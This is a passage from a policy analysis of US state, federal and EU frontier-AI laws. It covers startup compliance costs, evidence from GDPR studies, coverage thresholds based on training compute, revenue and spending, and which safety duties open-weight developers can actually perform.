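| Legal uncertainty | Finding out whether an adapted model counts | Yes, if the startup is near the boundary |
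| Differing state rules | Changing a chatbot to suit each state | Seldom from frontier laws, often from other AI laws |
| Costs passed down by model suppliers | Higher prices, stricter contracts or later access | Yes, if it builds on a covered model |

The $2 million in the example is a direct compliance cost, and California's SB 53 places most such costs on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. For the smallest of these, $2 million would be 0.4% of revenue. Appenzeller and Perault mention a company that reached $500 million in annualised revenue after about 15 months with few employees. Such a company could pay for compliance, but it would have to quickly build the kind of department that Google has had for years. The next section covers whether revenue is the right threshold.

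Legal uncertainty can also affect some companies that the law exempts. A startup that adapts an open-weight model may not know how much computation the original developer used. If a law counts that computation as well as the startup's own, the startup can't work out its total. Most startups are so far below any threshold that they needn't worry, but a company that retrains an existing model as heavily as Cursor did might need a lawyer to learn that it is exempt.

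Costs can also reach a startup through its supplier. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), published by the startup association Engine, warns that rules for the largest models still affect the companies that build on them. The effect on prices is probably small. A developer that spent $20 million a year on compliance and took in $10 billion could recover the cost by raising its prices 0.2%, so a startup that pays $3 million a year for access would pay $6,000 more.

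Delays and contract terms could hurt more. A supplier might require a startup to verify its customers' identities or keep records of what they do. Under licensing, a late approval would hold up every product that depended on the new model. Guests at a New York roundtable in June 2026 complained that slow access to new AI tools was already a handicap (Axios, 2026), though the American Innovators Network had sponsored the event.

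### Fifty sets of rules

In 2025 and 2026, startup groups often complained more about differences between state laws, which they call a patchwork, than about any single duty. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) counts more than 1,500 AI bills that legislators in 45 states had introduced by March 2026, already more than in all of 2025. Engine points out that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations.

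A large company can build a separate version of its product for a state with burdensome laws, or leave that state with little loss. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that startups can't easily do either, or pass the cost on to customers. Some startups have no full-time lawyer, and according to a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, they would have to take engineers off product development to comply with a new state law.

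Most bills never become law, so counting them overstates the problem. Engine found that at least a dozen of the nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in 34 states had passed. But a few harsh laws can do a lot of damage. Engine describes a Tennessee statute that makes it a felony to knowingly train an AI system to provide emotional support, among other things, and lets people sue for $150,000. Startups that sell conversational tutors or customer service bots have good reason to worry about that law.

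But these are mostly laws about products. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois share a template, and a seven-person company is unlikely to fall under any of them. When Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, the coalition said in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* that it appreciated her amendments for Little Tech but still objected that the act added to the patchwork.

The patchwork argument is also awkward for Andreessen Horowitz, because the firm wants legislators to regulate how people use AI, not how companies develop it. New state rules on use are the most likely to affect a small company with customers in 50 states. Perault can reply that he would rather have prosecutors enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection than have states write new ones for each kind of product. That would avoid most of the patchwork, but it would leave states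 little to add for frontier models.

Companies can also challenge the patchwork of state laws in court. The US Constitution limits state laws that burden trade between states, and judges may strike down a law if the burden is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In April 2026 xAI sued over Colorado's broad AI Act, partly on this ground. The Justice Department joined the case, and a court paused enforcement. In May the state replaced the act with a narrower law focused on notice and disclosure. Ramaswamy and Perault concede that judges in such cases almost never have systematic data on a law's costs or benefits. Legislators have the same problem, so both sides often cite Europe's experience with privacy law.

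### What Europe's privacy law did to young companies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's privacy law. Since May 2018 it has applied to organisations that handle the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the organisations are based. It gives people rights over their data, restricts what companies may do with that data without consent, and allows fines of up to 4% of revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

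In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared the change in the number of venture deals in the EU with the change in the United States, using deals from January 2014 to April 2019. Suppose Europe had 100 deals a month before the law and 90 afterwards, while America went from 200 to 240. American deals grew by 20%, so without the law Europe might have had 120. Its 90 deals are 25% below that, even though they fell by only 10%.

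The study found that monthly deals in the EU fell 26.1% relative to the United States. According to INFORMS (2021), the association that publishes the journal, the relative fall was about 31% for data-related companies, 30.3% for companies up to three years old and 34% for early-stage deals. Part of the gap could come from investors moving money from Europe to America, which would lower the EU count and raise the US one. Comparing the EU with the rest of the world gave similar results, so such moves are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The data end less than a year after the law took effect, and the largest effects came in the first six months.

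A follow-up study looked at American investors in Europe, and its results have changed across revisions. In April 2025, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reported that European deals led by US investors fell 20.63% relative to deals for American companies. Deals by EU investors fell 12.98%, but that drop was not statistically significant. The probability of a joint deal between EU and US investors rose by about 37%, partly offsetting the loss.

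The latest version, by a partly different team (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), has a stricter design that also compares industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't. This helps to separate the law's effect from anything else that made Europe less attractive to investors. In the data-dependent industries, funding rounds with US investors and no EU participants fell by 19.2% in relative terms. This is close to the older number but measures something else, since a US investor can lead a round that Europeans also join. The new version's summary no longer mentions a rise in joint deals, so people who cite the working paper should say which version they mean. The decline may have been temporary. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) puts the fall in US investors' deals at 13% and reports that it eventually moderated.

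In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. Of the 650 German developers they surveyed, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

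Most of the apps that left had few users, so their departure may have done little harm. The loss of new apps is more worrying, because the number that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell almost as steeply as the total. The law therefore also kept out some apps that people would have wanted. This matters for venture funding because investors are bad at predicting which startups will succeed, and an investment they skip as barely worthwhile might have become a large company.

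The size of the app effect is much less certain than its direction. The law covered any app with users in Europe, wherever it was made, so Janßen and colleagues had no clearly unaffected group for comparison. New apps also became rarer before the law took effect. The researchers think developers were anticipating it. They found a similar decline in Apple's store, so a change at Google is an unlikely explanation. But a general slump in the app market would have affected both stores, so this comparison can't rule one out.

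Other studies measured the GDPR's effect on profits. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and a co-author found that technology companies exposed to the regulation lost 2.1% of their profits but no sales. An earlier account of that research, VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*, reported no significant effect on the largest technology companies, while small ones lost about twice the average. Koski and Valmari, in *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance*, found that profit margins grew 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less at data-intensive European companies than at American ones, and that small and medium-sized companies did worst. Together, these studies are fairly consistent evidence that a broad rule with heavy paperwork is harder on small companies than on large ones.

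### Guesses about the cost of AI rules

The evidence on AI rules themselves is much weaker. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one forecast that the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system, and another that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17% figure dates from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the act, so it can't include the duties on frontier models that legislators added later. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that high costs give companies a reason to avoid as many requirements as they can while respecting the letter of the law. If they did, they would spend less than forecast and the public would get less protection.

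PerceptIn, a startup that makes small self-driving vehicles, comes up repeatedly in this debate. It spent an average of $344,000 on compliance for each deployment and about $150,000 on research and development, according to HKS Student Policy Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization Maybe Holding Start-Ups Back*. Fortune's opinion piece *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) uses the case to argue against American state laws and praises China for rules that don't change at state lines. But *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023), which draws on the company's own experience, describes the Chinese framework as blurry and says that PerceptIn couldn't budget for compliance when it first launched there. The company had budgeted only for ordinary expenses, such as a safety driver and a surveillance camera. PerceptIn also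 has to satisfy regulators about much more than a software company does, because it puts driverless vehicles among pedestrians.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute tried to improve on official forecasts. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), he asked three language models to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours it would take to comply with each of three rules. Two were Californian privacy regulations, and the third was a proposed federal requirement for developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

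| First-year hours per company | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 (with Grok) | 400–580 (with Claude) |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Federal reporting by AI developers | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

The official numbers are uncertain. The federal estimate was 5,000 hours in total for between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours per company, but with five companies it would be 1,000. He also cites a 2018 review in which Congress's auditors examined 200 official paperwork estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

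The language models' answers are no firmer. They were also guesses, since the models had no records of what companies had spent, and they may agree only because the models were trained on similar texts. In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025), Rinehart used the same method on a bill about automated decisions and got ten-year costs from $620,000 to $8.3 million per company. Part of that 13.4-fold spread arises because the low figure is for a business that uses such a system and the high one is for a developer. Rinehart described his earlier estimates as "heroic" and offered them as a check on the official ones.

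He also had the models estimate compliance time for an early version of New York's RAISE Act, and their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 staff hours in the first year. At $150 an hour, the upper figure comes to $421,500, or less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The real cost would be higher, because this figure leaves out the computation used in testing and any auditor's fee. But a company of that size could manage even several times that amount.

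Actual spending would be much better evidence, but neither California nor any frontier developer appears to have published what SB 53 has cost in its first year. Companies may not want to reveal it, and a company that was already writing a safety framework voluntarily would struggle to say how much of the work was due to the law.

### From privacy law to frontier law

The GDPR studies show that broad rules can hurt small companies, but they don't show that frontier laws do. The GDPR covered almost every company that handled Europeans' data, even small shops with a mailing list, while SB 53 covers perhaps five to eight companies. The GDPR also reduced what some businesses could earn, and 38% of the German app developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. A law that makes OpenAI publish a safety framework doesn't stop a startup from selling anything, so it gives investors less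 reason to leave than the GDPR did.

One problem that startups had with the GDPR also applies to AI safety laws. Jia and colleagues explain that young companies often relied on large platforms to work out how to comply, and that many of the platforms announced their plans only around the date the GDPR took effect. The startups had to wait, and some had to adapt again when the platforms changed their plans. A startup that builds on a frontier model depends on its supplier in much the same way, even if no safety law mentions such startups.

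Some established companies oppose safety rules, which may seem odd if those rules protect them. NetChoice, a trade association for large internet businesses, warned of a "compliance nightmare" in its *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025) and objected to holding developers responsible for other people's misuse. In 2026 it also criticised the audits in the federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, endorsed the Illinois law after opposing similar efforts elsewhere.

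A large company may oppose a rule that protects it from competition, because the rule can still lose it money. Suppose a rule costs an established developer $50 million a year and discourages rivals who would have taken $30 million of its profits. The developer will oppose the rule because it loses $20 million a year overall. If it later adopts most of the measures voluntarily, the rule might add only $10 million to its costs, and supporting the rule becomes profitable. So a company's change of position can reflect its own costs as much as its view of safety.

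Compliance is unlikely to keep competitors from building frontier models, though. A new entrant that spends $200 million on a model would add 1% to its costs by spending $2 million on compliance, and it would need chips and researchers with or without the rules. Rules are more likely to protect incumbents if they also cover cheap models and ordinary applications, or if they require licenses, which a company with a long relationship with the regulator might get faster.

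Supporters of regulation answer that safer products attract customers. A hospital might buy an AI tool sooner if the developer of the underlying model had passed an outside audit, and the startup selling the tool would benefit without paying for the audit. Funcas argues more broadly that the cost of the EU's AI Act is "arguably a strategic down payment" on a trusted European market. Evidence from privacy law offers some support. Janßen and colleagues cite studies in which companies lost customers, but those who remained became valuable enough to make up for the loss.

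If each company has to earn trust separately, however, small companies are at a disadvantage, just as they are with compliance costs. At a 50% profit margin, a company needs $4 million in extra sales to recover $2 million in compliance costs. That is 40% growth for a company with $10 million in revenue and 0.04% for one with $10 billion. The argument that trust offsets compliance costs works better when a few large suppliers pay for the checks and thousands of small customers benefit from those suppliers' reputation, which is roughly how the frontier laws distribute the work.

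Researchers most need data from AI startups. Bessen, Impink and colleagues surveyed some for *GDPR and the Importance of Data to AI Startups* (2020), but they asked about privacy rules, and well before the first frontier law. Nobody seems to have measured how much startups outside these laws pay in legal fees because of them, or whether their suppliers have changed prices or contracts. Ramaswamy and Perault propose that states estimate costs before passing a law and review them afterwards, and that companies report their spending anonymously through a government website. Andreessen Horowitz could publish anonymous totals from the companies it funds without waiting for that website, since its partners sit on startups' boards.

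Researchers would find it hard to repeat the GDPR studies even with better records. The laws directly cover too few companies for a statistical comparison. Comparing startups in California with startups in Texas wouldn't help much, because both may sell in California and buy access to the same models. A more promising method would be to compare startups that build on covered models with similar ones that build on smaller models, tracking their funding, contracts and release dates before and after the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

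## Which companies and models should be covered

The main answer to the cost objection is to exempt most companies. A law that covers eight developers doesn't make a seven-person startup hire an auditor. The dispute is then over which companies the law should cover. Singer and colleagues list this choice among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

### What each measure stands in for

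Ideally, a law would cover every model that could contribute to a catastrophe and no others. Nobody can directly observe which models those are, so legislators rely on four proxies.

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is a proxy for capability, because models trained with more computation have generally been able to do more. Engineers often estimate it as

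C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses at each step and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 400 billion such parameters and 40 trillion tokens needs about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 line in several American laws and bills. With 500 billion parameters it needs 1.2 × 10^26 and crosses the line. The developer can work this out before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. Outsiders can check the answer only if the developer publishes both numbers.

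Appenzeller and Perault of Andreessen Horowitz favour using revenue to decide which companies are covered, because it is a proxy for the ability to pay for compliance. This answers the cost objection well, but revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a company can build a very capable model before it has any customers.

Development spending shows whether a company has the means to build frontier models, even if it sells nothing. It is harder to audit than revenue because the company has to decide which salaries and computing costs count. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, counts spending on security and evaluation toward the total. A developer just below the threshold could therefore become subject to heavier duties by testing its models more thoroughly. Congress could avoid this by excluding both kinds of spending.

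Tested capability is the closest of the four to what legislators care about. A law could cover any model that passed a set test, such as one for writing attack software. But someone has to train the model and pay for the test before anyone knows whether the law applies.

### The thresholds in force and in Congress

Most of the frontier laws and bills set their coverage thresholds using computation and one or two financial measures. The FRONTIER figures come from the July text of Trahan's bill, which she has since revised. Targeted News Service carried her announcement of a summary of the revised bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow, so the final figures may differ.

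| Rule | Training computation | Revenue | Development spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, basic duties | More than 10^26 | No test | No test |
| SB 53 and RAISE, fuller duties | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million a year | No test |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10^25 | No test | No test |
| FRONTIER, basic duties | More than 10^26 | No test | No test |
| FRONTIER, large developers | More than 10^26 | Over $50 million in 36 months | At least $1 billion in 36 months |
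| FRONTIER, very large developers | More than 10^26 | Over $5 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion in 36 months |

California's legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while they were considering the bill. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the increase among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents. FRONTIER's lower revenue threshold is far below that, at an average of about $17 million a year, but a developer must also have spent a billion dollars to be covered.

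The EU threshold is ten times lower than the American one, so the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have systemic-risk duties in Europe but no frontier duties in California. The EU threshold is also less rigid. A model that crosses 10^25 is presumed to have systemic risk, but the developer can try to rebut this. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable or has a comparable impact, based on factors such as test results and the number of users.

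### Four invented companies

To see what these numbers do, suppose four companies all offer their products in California and the EU:

- A legal-software startup pays for access to another company's model and trains nothing. It has $10 million in annual revenue.
- A medical startup downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^24. Its annual revenue is $20 million.
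- A laboratory has spent $2 billion over three years and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its annual revenue is also $20 million.
- A foreign company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and gives the weights away. It has spent $3 billion on AI in three years and belongs to a retail group with $20 billion in annual revenue.

| Company | SB 53 | EU systemic-risk duties | FRONTIER (July text) |
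|---|---|---|---|
| Legal-software startup | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Medical startup | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear |
| Laboratory | Basic duties | Covered | Large developer |
| Foreign company | Fuller duties | Covered | Large developer |

All three regulate the developers of frontier models, not their customers, so they do not cover the legal-software startup. CSIS makes the same point about SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

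The medical startup is a harder case. SB 53 applies to a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model, and the startup has used only a hundredth of that. FRONTIER's total includes "the original training run" and later fine-tuning, but the July text doesn't make clear whether someone else's training run counts. If it does, the startup would have to publish a transparency report on a model whose training it knows little about, though one more sentence in the bill could prevent this.

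Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes responsible for it as a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The medical startup used only 0.5%, while Cursor's Composer 2, at roughly three times the original computation, would far exceed the limit. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

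This rule is a sensible way to divide up paperwork, but it doesn't address some of the danger. The startup could use the same 10^24 operations to remove a model's safeguards without becoming a frontier developer under either California's computation test or the European one-third rule.

The laboratory shows the problem with relying on revenue. It has a frontier model and $2 billion to spend, but California would not require it to publish a safety framework until its revenue had grown 25-fold. FRONTIER does better because it would cover the laboratory, whose revenue over 36 months comes to $60 million. But if the laboratory had earned $15 million a year, its total would be $45 million and it would escape FRONTIER's audit, however much it had spent.

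That result fits badly with the sponsors' explanation. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin said that the bill spared startups by tying coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments". A company that has invested a billion dollars can pay an auditor whether or not it has customers, so the revenue test seems unnecessary at this tier. The problem was worse in an earlier draft from June, which applied a $50 million revenue test to every frontier developer, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under that draft, a laboratory with no revenue would have had no duties as a frontier developer.

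Legislators could also drop the money tests. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed this in a 2025 bill that would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing. The bill would apply to any developer whose systems crossed a computation threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The laboratory would be covered from the start, but so would a university or non-profit that managed to obtain enough computing power.

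The foreign company is covered nearly everywhere on paper. SB 53 and FRONTIER include affiliates' revenue, so the revenue from the group's shops counts even though the model earns nothing. Under the EU Act, releasing a model for free can still count as putting it on the market. But a state attorney general may have no practical way to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. If the same developer were independent and had annual revenue of $100 million, it would have only the basic duties in California.

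A company might also be able to build a competitive model without crossing the compute threshold. DeepSeek reports that its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at each step and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. V3 still performed close to the leading models of its time on many tests.

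### How the lines go out of date

A fixed computation threshold becomes less accurate over time. It covers more models than intended as computation gets cheaper, and it misses models it was meant to cover as developers learn to get more capability from each operation.

As computation gets cheaper, smaller companies can afford to train models that cross the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would have cost about $70 million in mid-2024. If the price of computation falls by 30% a year, the same run would cost about $29 million at the end of 2026 and about $10 million at the end of 2029. A startup with an ordinary round of venture funding could then become a frontier developer, even if its model was far behind the best. SB 53's revenue test would still exempt it from the fuller duties, but the EU threshold includes no such exemption.

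Capable models can stay below the threshold when developers get more from each operation. Distillation is one way to do this, because the student model benefits from computation that someone else paid for. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, tried to address this by covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. The governor's amendments later brought the act's scope largely into line with that of California's law. The EU Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but not the much larger amount used to train the teacher model.

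Computation at run time can also increase what a model can do, without adding to its training total. A developer can train a model with a modest amount of computation, then let it work longer on each problem or try many times. Suppose a model writes a working attack program in one of every 100 attempts, on average. A user who lets it try 300 times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, has a 95% chance of getting at least one working program.

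The best-known estimates of falling AI costs measure the cost of getting answers from a trained model, not the cost of training one. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. This doesn't mean that training a model to that standard became 13 times cheaper each year, so it would be a mistake to use the number to predict when small firms will cross 10^26.

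Epoch AI's estimate means that many more people can soon afford to use a dangerous ability, and that a user who could once pay for one attempt can later pay for hundreds. A threshold that ignores run-time computation will therefore miss more of the risk each year, even if nobody trains a larger model.

### Staying just below a line

A threshold can also change what companies do. In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a company has 50 employees, including a duty to set up a works council and stricter procedures for large-scale dismissals. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found an unusually large number just below the threshold and too few above it, because some productive companies stayed small when they should have grown. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent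 of a 2.3% tax on labour.

AI developers have weaker reasons to do this with revenue. Compliance costs so little relative to $500 million in revenue that few companies would turn down growth to avoid it. They have a stronger reason to delay under FRONTIER, because a developer that becomes "very large" must accept ongoing outside assessment of its safeguards. But $10 billion in spending is hard to hide or postpone for long. Counting affiliates and measuring over 36 months also stops a company from avoiding the threshold by moving its costs into a subsidiary or the next financial year.

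Training computation is easier to adjust. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25, just under a 10^26 threshold, and probably lose very little capability. It could then make up the difference with distillation or more computation at run time. This would be harmless if the slightly smaller model were also slightly safer, but the developer might only have reached the same abilities by another route. Regulators should therefore be suspicious of a cluster of models just under the threshold, even though developers can stay below it without breaking any rule.

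### Revising the numbers

All of these laws and bills allow some revision, but they differ in who can change the thresholds and in which direction. California's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations every year. According to the law firm Goodwin, the department has to consider whether a person can tell that the law applies and whether outsiders can verify it. Those factors would favour thresholds based on computation and revenue over ones based on tested capability. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would still have to pass a new law to change a threshold.

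The European Commission can change its threshold without a full new law. FRONTIER would let the Under Secretary of Commerce raise the American thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The July text requires a review at least every two years, and no increase could take effect until at least 180 days after publication. Two years is a long time between reviews when open models are only months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability.

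The one-way rule is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill, which directs the Under Secretary to cover the models and developers that "present catastrophic risk" and to consider improvements in algorithmic efficiency. Those improvements make smaller models more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Startups would object that they can't plan around a threshold an official can lower, but a long notice period would address most of that objection.

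People disagree about what the threshold is for. If it is meant to identify the most capable current models, it should rise as the best models improve, which is the purpose of SB 53's yearly review. If it is meant to identify models that could cause a catastrophe, a model that was dangerous in 2026 is still dangerous in 2029 unless hospitals, banks and governments have improved their defences. Raising the threshold would then free the model's developer from its duties merely because another developer had built a more dangerous one.

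Revising the thresholds also requires staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the new office would have to review the thresholds while licensing verifiers, writing rules and reading incident reports. An overworked office would probably leave the thresholds unchanged.

Tiers make a badly chosen threshold a less serious mistake. A company that just crosses a threshold takes on a few more duties instead of all of them, and a regulator can collect basic information about companies that may soon cross the next one. FRONTIER's tiers do this better than SB 53's because their fuller duties begin at a much lower revenue. But each tier adds a threshold for companies to track, and tiers based on computation still miss a capable model that falls below all of them.

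### Testing every model instead

A law based only on tested capability would cover distilled models, models that rely on computation at run time, and models built with methods not yet discovered. But every developer would have to test its model to find out whether it was exempt, and thresholds were meant to remove that burden.

Suppose a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities costs $500,000, or 2.5% of the medical startup's annual revenue. If a $5,000 automated test came first and only one model in 50 then needed the full set, the expected cost would fall to $15,000, less than 0.1% of the startup's revenue. But the cheaper test would miss some dangerous models. If it allowed ten attempts at each task, the model that succeeds once in 100 attempts would usually fail all ten and never get the full tests.

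The government could pay to test the models most likely to matter, such as the 200 or so most downloaded from Hugging Face. Full tests on all of them would cost $100 million at $500,000 each, but the actual cost would be much lower because many are too small or specialised to need the full tests. Startups and volunteers would pay nothing unless the results brought their model under the law.

This would work best alongside a computation threshold. Developers above the threshold would have duties automatically and would know so in advance. A regulator could test a particular model below the threshold and extend some or all of those duties to it, much as the European Commission can already designate individual models. The medical startup would then need to worry only if its changes had produced an unusually dangerous model. But the regulator would often see a small developer's model for the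 first time on the day of its release. If the weights were open, people would have downloaded copies before the tests were finished.

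## Safety duties after a model's weights are released

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot get the copies back. Some laws and bills would make a developer monitor how people use its model, prevent misuse, shut the model down in an emergency or withdraw it. Open-weight developers' main legal objection is that they give up the control needed to do these things when they publish the weights, so any such duty amounts to a ban on open release, even if the bill never mentions open models.

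Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow a dangerous model, and would require them to build the technical capacity to do so. OpenAI can do this for models on its own servers, but Reflection could not do it for a copy of Beam on someone else's computer. If the duty covers such copies, a company subject to the act could comply only by keeping its weights private.

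### How much control a developer gives up

The claim about control is largely right, but a developer has full control until it publishes the weights. It can also release a model in stages. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that policymakers wrongly treat AI as either open or closed, an oversimplification that comes from open-source software. A company might sell access to a model for three months, give the weights to a few vetted researchers for three more, and only then publish them. It would learn about some dangers while it could still act on them. Many open developers, including DeepSeek, also run a hosted version, which they can monitor and switch off like any closed model.

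A licence gives a developer legal rights over downloaded copies but little practical control. Tech Policy Press' *How to Regulate Unsecured Open-Source AI* notes that licence terms don't constrain hostile states and scammers, who already operate outside the law. The terms matter more to a bank or a hospital, which has lawyers and something to lose. Some licences also prevent the developer from withdrawing permission later, such as Apache 2.0, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss and which grants an irrevocable copyright licence.

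Such duties amount to a ban only for the models a law covers. With a threshold like California's, a shutdown duty would stop a handful of companies from publishing their best models, but nearly all of the two million models on Hugging Face would be exempt. The duty would still be serious for a company whose business is open frontier models.

Legislators can avoid the ban by limiting the duty to copies the developer controls. The developer then has no duty over the copies criminals are most likely to use. A company that disliked the duty could also escape much of it by publishing the weights and closing its hosted service. Legislators who think some weights are too dangerous to publish would do better to prohibit their release openly and defend that choice than to write a duty nobody can perform.

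### Which duties can open developers perform?

The table compares a company that publishes a frontier model's weights, a volunteer project with almost no budget, and a hosting platform such as Hugging Face.

| Duty | Open-weight company | Volunteer project | Hosting platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety plan | Yes | Yes, a short one | Yes, for what it hosts |
| Test before release | Yes | Cheap automated tests only | Only if it holds back uploads |
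| Disclose results | Yes | Yes | Can require a model card |
| Report incidents | Those it learns of | Those it learns of | Those it learns of |
| Monitor use | Only on its own servers | No | Can count downloads, but not see use |
| Shut the model down | Only on its own servers | No | Only copies it runs itself |
| Recall the model | Can warn users and offer a corrected version | Can warn users | Can remove the page and warn account holders |

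An open-weight company can plan and test as well as a closed one, but its tests have to cover more because users can change the weights. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then measured the result. A volunteer group could not afford such an experiment, but it could publish the results of a cheap automated test.

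An open developer can meet the incident-reporting deadlines in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act even if it first hears of an attack on the news. SB 53 allows 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, allows 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. But neither rule requires developers to look for incidents, and those that don't host their models will hear of fewer. A law could require developers to invite and read reports from businesses that use their models, which they can do without controlling anyone's copy.

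The definition of an incident needs more care. The July text includes any unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights. Apache 2.0 lets users modify the weights, so a criminal who removed the safeguards from a model under that licence would not have made an unauthorised change. Under a licence that prohibited removing safeguards, the same act might count as an incident, and the developer would have to report every case it learned of. A developer could then reduce its paperwork by choosing the more permissive licence.

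Neither the developer nor the platform can monitor or shut down a model running on a private computer. They can still attempt a recall, but it would only partly work. When a carmaker recalls a car, it warns the owner and offers a repair, but the owner may ignore the letter. A developer can likewise publish a warning and a corrected version, and a platform can take down the old one. Most businesses would probably switch to the corrected version, but an attacker would keep the old copy.

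A developer can also partly prevent misuse by leaving material about weapons out of the training data, though it can't stop someone from adding some later. The objection about control therefore holds for monitoring, shutdown and any recall that has to retrieve every copy, but not for planning, testing, disclosure and incident reporting, which make up most of what SB 53 requires.

### Why a permanent release may need more testing

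But a developer that can't correct a mistake after release has more reason to find it beforehand.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden ability that would cause $10 million of harm a week. A developer that hosts the model notices after four weeks and fixes it, so the expected harm is $400,000. If the developer publishes the weights, people misuse the model for two years, until better models replace it, and the expected harm is $10.4 million. A test that catches half of such abilities saves $200,000 if the model is hosted and $5.2 million if the weights are published. If the test costs $500,000, it is worth running only before publishing the weights.

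The example leaves out the benefits users lose while they wait for the test. If delaying an open release cost users more than $4.7 million in benefits, the test would do more harm than good. The example also assumes the model is equally dangerous for the whole two years, although hospitals and banks might improve their defences in that time. Still, the argument supports testing an open model at least as thoroughly as a closed one with the same abilities.

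Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a similar position. According to Mishcon de Reya, he wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for smaller developers. The firm considers this the right structure and thinks a rule based on capability is easier to justify in law than one based on openness. But it doesn't want AI companies to set the thresholds alone, because a rich company with closed models can more easily afford testing than a small open-source team. It also doubts that keeping weights closed achieves more than delay.

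### The same rules for open and closed models

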